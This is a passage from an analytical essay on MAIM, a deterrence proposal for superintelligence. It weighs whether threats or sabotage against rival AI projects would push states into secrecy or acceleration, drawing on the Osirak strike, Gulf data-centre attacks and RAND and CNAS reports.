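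This is the closest parallel in AI so far to Iraq's reaction, and it partly fits premise 3. The Emirates responded to attacks by dispersing and protecting their computers, but have shown little sign of trying to hide them. They had already failed to keep the first site secret. In April Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of its location, which was not publicly known, and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". Two people familiar with the project confirmed that the map was correct. Reuters, which broke the story, could not establish how the new plan would affect the project's cost or schedule.

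Partial hardening might also make MAIM more dangerous without making it useless. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes. A state can strengthen its computer security much faster than it can build underground, so its rivals may lose their milder options first.

### When an attack would backfire

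Simple arithmetic shows what the acceleration claim requires. The numbers here are an illustration and do not describe any real project.

Suppose a project has R years of work left. An attack destroys work that would take L years to redo at the old pace, and the alarmed government then speeds the project up by a factor of m. The project now needs (R + L)/m more years instead of R, so it finishes earlier than it would have without the attack only if m is greater than 1 + L/R.

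| Years of work left (R) | Years of work lost (L) | The attack backfires if m is above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 1.025 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

With ten years left, a government can make up for three lost years by working just over 30% faster, because the extra speed adds up over the decade. With one year left, it has to work more than four times as fast. If most of the know-how survives and the project loses only three months, even a government with one year left has to work just over 25% faster.

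An attack that does not backfire may still delay the project by less than the attacker hoped. If the project is one year from finishing (R = 1), the attack destroys three years' work (L = 3), and the project then doubles its speed, the remaining four years of work take two years. The attack has delayed the project by one year.

The formula also leaves out any delay before the speed-up starts, which makes the objection look stronger. If the government needs a year to reorganise after the attack, a project that had one year left can't finish sooner than it would have without the attack, however fast it then goes.

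Iraq resembled the third row more than the second. It was years from a bomb, and losing Osirak set it back only a little, although the switch to enrichment added work. So a fairly modest increase in effort could have produced a bomb sooner.

A leading AI project may have much less time left. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, judged that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months to years to get from there to superintelligence. If R is two or three years, an attack that destroys three years' work backfires only if the project then runs at least twice as fast. If these forecasts are too early, as many technology forecasts have been, R is larger and a smaller speed-up would make the attack backfire.

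By the same arithmetic, the mild, early sabotage that MAIM recommends as a warning could backfire more easily. If a cyberattack delays a five-year project by one month and the government responds by working just 2% faster, the project finishes sooner than it would have without the attack. The attack might not provoke even that much extra effort.

### What survives an attack

Ideas and staff can survive the loss of a building, and so can trained models if copies are kept elsewhere. Amazon's sites in the Gulf give some idea of how this works. Iranian drones damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from firefighting did further damage. Six months later, Haranas reports, Amazon's Bahrain region was effectively offline, and the company had given up on recovering data stored only in one of its three zones in the Emirates. But most customers were running again in other regions, using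 backups or data they could still copy.

Amazon was replacing the damaged equipment but could not give a date for restoring service. Repairs are also little use if the attacker keeps striking, and Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that Iranian cruise missiles hit the Bahrain site months after the first attack.

L was small for a customer with a backup and another site to move to. A leading AI project could also keep backups, but it would have more trouble finding another site, because it would need a vast number of suitable chips and few owners leave such chips idle. Justin Copie, who runs a firm that works with Amazon, told Haranas that people don't realise how scarce computing capacity is. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the supply chains for the best AI hardware are fragile enough for a powerful state to block them for months or years. The Gulf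 strikes hit ordinary cloud services, so they are better evidence about how long buildings take to recover than about how much an AI project would lose.

### Room to go faster

Saddam could speed up Iraq's nuclear programme largely by deciding to, because Iraq had not been putting all the money and people it could into building a bomb.

AI companies have left much less of their resources unused. A single company can spend $220 billion in a year and still fail to meet demand. More government money may do little at first, because factories cannot quickly make more chips and power companies cannot quickly connect more sites. AI research also already has plenty of political and commercial attention. If an attack on an American or Chinese project led only to a bigger budget, the project would probably not come close to doubling its speed within a year.

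A government could still speed up an AI project by redirecting chips the country already has. Rival companies divide these chips between them and use many of them to serve customers. The government could take over the industry or order it to pool its chips in one project. An attack might give the government the political support to do so.

One public model of attacks on AI computing power estimates what such pooling would achieve. It uses "effective compute", which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a new algorithm needs half as much computation for the same result, effective compute doubles. The model assumes that a certain level of effective compute is enough for superintelligence and projects when the United States and China would reach it. It also assumes that China's share of the world's computing power falls from about 14% at the outset to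 9% by the time of an attack, and that algorithms improve as researchers get more computing power for experiments. The model then removes some of a country's hardware and calculates how much later that country would reach the level needed for superintelligence.

Suddenly losing even 90% of a country's computing power causes surprisingly little delay, because each year's new chips outnumber the previous year's. Interrupting the supply of new chips can cause almost ten times as much delay, but less once a project has most of the chips it needs. Repeated losses cause the longest delays. Across the scenarios, the delay is very roughly one to five years, and at most three years for an attack in the last year before superintelligence.

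In the model, the government then pools the surviving computing power by giving nine-tenths of it to the leading company, which stops serving customers and uses all of it for research. This nearly cancels the delay from a large attack. After some weaker attacks, the leading company ends up with more computing power than it would have had without an attack. This is the best support so far for the claim that attacking an AI project could speed it up.

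It generously assumes that the pooling happens in the same month as the attack, with no time lost to lawsuits, resignations or moving software between different kinds of chips. It also assumes that the government keeps paying for new data centres on the old schedule, even if private investors lose confidence. The model covers only the loss of hardware, not what spies or corrupted software would do to a project, and its forecasts of chip production and algorithmic progress are uncertain.

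Pooling more chips does not speed up research in proportion, either. The model assumes that, before an attack, customers use 37% of the leading company's most advanced computing power. If the company stopped serving them, it would have about 1.6 times as much computing power for research, but m would rise by less because of diminishing returns. Most of the gain would have to come from other companies' chips.

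It is also unclear how much of the gain the attack would cause, since a government that feared its rival enough to seize an entire industry might do so without being attacked. It is similarly unclear how much the Osirak strike contributed to the growth of Iraq's programme after 1981. If the government had already pooled its chips, the attack would destroy part of the pool, and the government would have few chips left to add to it.

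Even a delay of one to five years could be enough for MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja want it to hold off dangerous projects for some years, until states can agree on a system for checking on each other. After an actual strike, however, the two governments would have to negotiate that system while one was rebuilding what the other had destroyed.

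## Whether a threat provokes what a strike provokes

Premise 4 of the Osirak objection is that a threat of sabotage has the same effect on a state as an attack. But Saddam started his secret programme after Israel had destroyed the reactor, when nothing he did could save it. A state that has only been threatened still has its AI project, and may be able to keep most of it by staying short of the red line.

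How much this helps MAIM depends on whether MAIM is mainly a system of threats or of attacks, and its supporters have described it both ways. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) define it as a regime in which a bid for dominance "is met with preventive sabotage by rivals". *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a summary of their strategy, predicts that states "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects". In their reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja write instead that states would probably threaten sabotage. Iraq is a fair comparison if rivals attack every project that goes too far, because MAIM is then a policy of prevention. If threats are enough, the attacks never happen, and the objection depends on premise 4.

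### Why a threat needs a promise

A threat deters a state only if the state will be safer if it complies. That requires assurance, a credible promise to leave the state alone if it does. A state that expects an attack whatever it does may as well hide its project and carry on.

Some simple algebra shows how much this matters. Suppose a state believes there is a probability p that its rival will attack even if it complies, and a probability q that sabotage will stop its project if it races for superintelligence. An attack costs it C, on top of the lost chance of superintelligence, and winning the race is worth G. If it complies, it expects to lose pC. If it races, it expects (1 − q)G − qC. Complying is better when

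(q − p)C > (1 − q)G.

The left side depends on the difference between the two risks, so even a frightening threat deters little if complying is nearly as dangerous as racing. In an invented case where q is 0.8, a state that fully trusts its rival (p = 0) should comply as long as C is more than a quarter of G. If the state sees a 40% chance of being attacked even if it complies, C has to be more than half of G. If it thinks an attack is equally likely either way, no penalty is large enough. And if hiding the project cuts q to 0.5, even a state that fully trusts its rival will race unless C is greater than G.

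Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that giving up a project leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to sabotage. In the same inequality, that makes C close to zero, so racing is better unless sabotage is certain to succeed.

David Abecassis doubts that sabotage is anywhere near certain to work. His essay *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) separates deterrence by denial, which makes an action likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which adds some further harm. MAIM relies mostly on denial. But developers who discover tampering can go back to an earlier copy of the model. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects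 in secret, which slowed both down without stopping either, though he admits that the sample is small.

He concludes that MAIM would probably have to threaten things other than AI projects, which would raise C but also the danger of war. A higher C would make a trusting state more likely to comply, but it would also make secrecy more valuable to a state that meant to race anyway, because that state would have more to lose if its rival found the project.

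A decent answer to Rehman and colleagues, however, is that the inequality leaves out anything a state gains by complying. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to attack American AI, it would probably also agree to limit its own. A state that stops because its rival has stopped gets the rival's restraint in return, which a sabotaged state does not, but it has to believe that the rival really has stopped.

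### What inspections did for Osirak

Osirak gives governments a good reason to doubt that openness will protect them. The reactor was under IAEA safeguards, with French technicians on site, and Israel bombed it anyway. Inspectors were still monitoring Iran's uranium when Israel and the United States attacked in June 2025. A government that studied both cases might conclude that inspections help an attacker choose targets and do little to deter an attack.

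This is the best argument for premise 4, but the Iraqi case is not quite an example of a broken promise. Israel never offered to spare the reactor in return for inspections, and it had no part in running them. Under MAIM, the states making the threats could send their own inspectors, or at least help design the checks, which would give them more reason to believe the results.

But better inspections would not remove the motive for a preventive strike, which is fear of what a rival will be able to do later. Even if an inspector establishes that a data centre is not running an intelligence recursion today, a state considering a strike may still worry that it will run one next year, particularly if starting one takes only a change of software.

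Hendrycks and Khoja's own argument makes assurance look difficult, because if Russia could not trust an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully, states might not trust a promise not to attack compliant AI projects either. One reason to trust the second promise is that a state can see whether its rival is keeping it, and can start racing again if the rival breaks it. A state could do little about a broken promise once its rival had superintelligence. Delaney similarly says that the usual international pressures would no longer bind the United States at that stage.

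Vague red lines make assurance harder still. Hendrycks and Khoja defend them by citing American generals, who have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, and nobody has used one to take down the American power grid. But a state gives up nothing by staying far away from that line, since it only has to leave the grid alone. Staying far from automated AI research is much harder for a country with an AI industry. As the MIRI essay points out, a model that is better at programming is probably also better at AI research, and even its developers can't predict exactly what it will be able to do. A state could cross the line without meaning to, or stop well short of it and still alarm its rival. Hendrycks and Khoja propose continual talks about where the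 line is, which would help if both sides were candid.

### Transparency in return for restraint

Threats under MAIM are meant to lead to openness. According to a passage that Abecassis quotes, the threat of a maiming attack gives states leverage to demand inspections, so that they need not rely on spying alone. Abecassis calls this circular. A state has to be able to see a rival cross a red line before it can credibly threaten to respond, yet it would get the inspections it needs only after the threat had worked.

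Spying could break the circle at first, while security at AI companies is still weak. Abecassis considers escaping it by threatening targets that are easier to see, including some unrelated to dangerous AI. He calls this unprecedented, expects states to resist it as blackmail, and thinks any openness obtained this way would need very close checking.

The order of events is also a problem for a government with Osirak in mind, because it would have to let inspectors in now and trust its rivals to hold back later. The risk would depend on what it showed the inspectors. Rivals can already find the largest data centres from satellite images, so confirming their locations would reveal very little. Letting inspectors see what the computers are doing could reveal weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. An agreement that began with locations and numbers of chips would therefore require less trust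 than one that began with software, but it would provide less evidence of whether a recursion was under way.

### The defenders' replies

Hendrycks and Khoja answer several similar objections without mentioning Osirak. Their broadest reply is that states have a motive to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project whether or not anyone recommends MAIM. Arnold warns that states cannot observe each other's AI well, and Rehman and colleagues warn of attacks based on bad intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these are dangers of the race itself. If so, states have a motive to hide their projects even without MAIM, and MAIM is only partly to blame if they do.

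That is fair if governments already fear that a rival's AI could destroy them. Michael Mazarr of RAND does not think they do. He writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay ahead, and that Chinese experts, according to most reports, see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. If he is right, a government that announced red lines and rehearsed sabotage would give its rivals a new reason to hide their AI work.

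Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that threats are useful against a rival that keeps racing despite them, because it would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. This argument counts against the acceleration claim, and it is plausible for underground data centres. It is less plausible for vetting staff and closing off computer networks, which cost much less and may conceal more. It is also in some tension with the rest of MAIM, since the protection the rival buys makes the next act of sabotage harder. And because the threats are mutual, the state making them would have to pay for protection too.

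If a rival hardens its project and refuses to talk, they add, it has shown hostility, and other states can justifiably consider stronger measures. But states also harden facilities out of fear. The United Arab Emirates is planning to disperse and shield its data centres because Iran bombed Amazon's, and nobody takes this as a bid for world domination. Mazarr wants the United States to do much the same to promote stability. Refusing to negotiate is stronger evidence of hostility than hardening alone, although even Iran's refusal to readmit inspectors has several possible explanations. The reply also does not cover projects that rivals have not noticed.

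Hendrycks and Khoja make a stronger case for gradual escalation. Small acts of sabotage would show a rival that it was causing alarm before anyone launched a missile, and checks on where chips are, along with AI-assisted inspections of data centres, could eventually supplement spying and sabotage. Israel's campaign before 1981 lends this some support, since years of bombings and killings did not drive the Iraqi reactor project into secrecy. The case is weaker on timing, because Hendrycks and Khoja accept that states will not hurry to adopt verification without a strong reason. If threats are to supply that reason, they will come before inspections, and in the meantime a worried government could tighten its security much faster than diplomats could finish a treaty.

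Three months after the June 2025 strikes on Iran, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to "the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". They used the comparison to explain how MAIM differs from MAD, not to prove that MAIM would work. Iran has since become an awkward model for MAIM, because the IAEA lost track of its uranium and another war followed. It is also a poor example of deterrence, since the United States bombed Iran only after years of pressure had failed to end enrichment. And Iran could not have preempted America's nuclear programme in return, whereas MAIM is supposed to restrain two great powers at once.

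According to Mazarr's summary, Rehman and his co-authors argue instead that the threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They add that a state that reached superintelligence before the attack could prevent it. They fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watches the other obsessively and misreads what it sees.

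The argument that MAIM's threats lack credibility is in tension with the Osirak objection, though both count against MAIM. A threat that a state does not believe will not deter it, but neither will it frighten the state into rebuilding its AI industry in secret. Delaney notes that the United States might dismiss Chinese threats because China has issued so many "final warnings" that came to nothing. For a threat to do the harm that premise 4 predicts, the target must take it seriously enough to hide its AI work but not seriously enough to comply. This can happen, especially where hiding is easy, but in a narrower range of cases than the objection suggests.

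### What the objection does to Delaney's estimate

Delaney's 25% estimate for MAIM as a prediction rests on three probabilities. The Osirak argument would mainly lower the last, a 60% chance that the United States backs down after China sabotages its AI. Delaney acknowledges that American companies might instead carry on in underground data centres or spread training over many sites, and that politicians might think backing down looked weak. If Iraq's defiance persuaded someone to lower the 60% to 30%, the overall estimate would fall to about 13%.

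The chance of a delay would hardly change. His second step already requires a delay of at least six months, and multiplying his first two probabilities, 70% and 60%, gives a 42% chance of a delay that long even if the United States never backs down. He describes the 25% as the chance that MAIM slows AI by six months or more, which seems too low given how he defines the steps. Iraq's example therefore counts more against the hope that sabotage will make a state give up than against the hope that it will buy time. If the project were well hidden, however, the 60% would have to fall as well.

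His three steps don't separately cover a threat that works before anyone carries it out, which is the outcome MAIM's supporters most want, but he does discuss that case. He writes that if American leaders expected China to attack and expected themselves to give way, their best strategy might be "to not (visibly) race in the first place". The word "visibly" leaves room for a secret race, which is what the Osirak objection predicts.

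### Restraint and resilience

Mazarr proposes a way to avoid making the threat. Under his plan, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also watch foreign AI closely, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and make its society and infrastructure better able to survive attacks and accidents. He included, with approval, a summary of the plan by ChatGPT, which wrote that threats of disruption risk "encouraging secrecy, arms racing, and crisis instability". This is close to the Osirak objection, but it doesn't use Osirak as evidence.

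Yet Mazarr also recommends hiding and dispersing parts of America's AI infrastructure, which would undermine MAIM. He intends this to discourage a first strike, as hidden submarines do in nuclear deterrence. But he wants the United States to know as much as possible about Chinese AI, and China would presumably hide its infrastructure too.

Mazarr also concedes that trust is too low for promises to be enough by themselves. His plan depends heavily on his belief that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single advance lets one country dominate. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right about recursion, a state that kept its promise might have to stand by while its rival gained a permanent advantage. Mazarr's plan is less provocative than MAIM, but it does less to stop someone who has already decided to pursue a dangerous project.

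Frelinger and Mueller (2026) acknowledge the same limitation in another RAND proposal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Drawing on the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War, they recommend making American AI more resilient and developing ways to counter new weapons that a rival's AI might produce. Their strategy is meant to keep the United States from disaster however the race goes, not to win the race or slow it down. A rival would have less reason to hide from this strategy than from a threat of sabotage.

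### The CNAS report and its headlines

Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI*, the think tank report about strikes on Chinese data centres, is more cautious than much of its coverage. The report, which CNAS published on 27 August 2026, assumes for the sake of argument that artificial general intelligence is close or already exists. None of the nine recommendations in its summary mentions a strike. The closest is to hold "a scenario exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene". Others include preparing to steal the technology if China gets it first and opening diplomatic channels with China about AI. The two countries' leaders had told their officials in May to set up a channel for such talks.

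Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes as writing that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions", and that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. According to a French article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, he calls military strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war.

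The wording got stronger as the story spread. The Star's headline, *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026), reasonably describes an author who wants officials to think the option through. But the AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents calls the strikes a proposal.

Foreign readers reacted to the idea of strikes rather than to the scenario exercise. Hu Xijin, a former editor-in-chief in China's state media, warned that if America attacked Chinese data centres, China would fire missiles at the American mainland, according to SETN's *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」！中共戰狼嗆*. So at least one prominent Chinese commentator responded to talk of a strike by threatening retaliation, as in MAD, rather than by calling for the computers to be hidden. But Hu was not speaking for the government, and a government that had decided to hide its AI projects would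 be unlikely to announce it.
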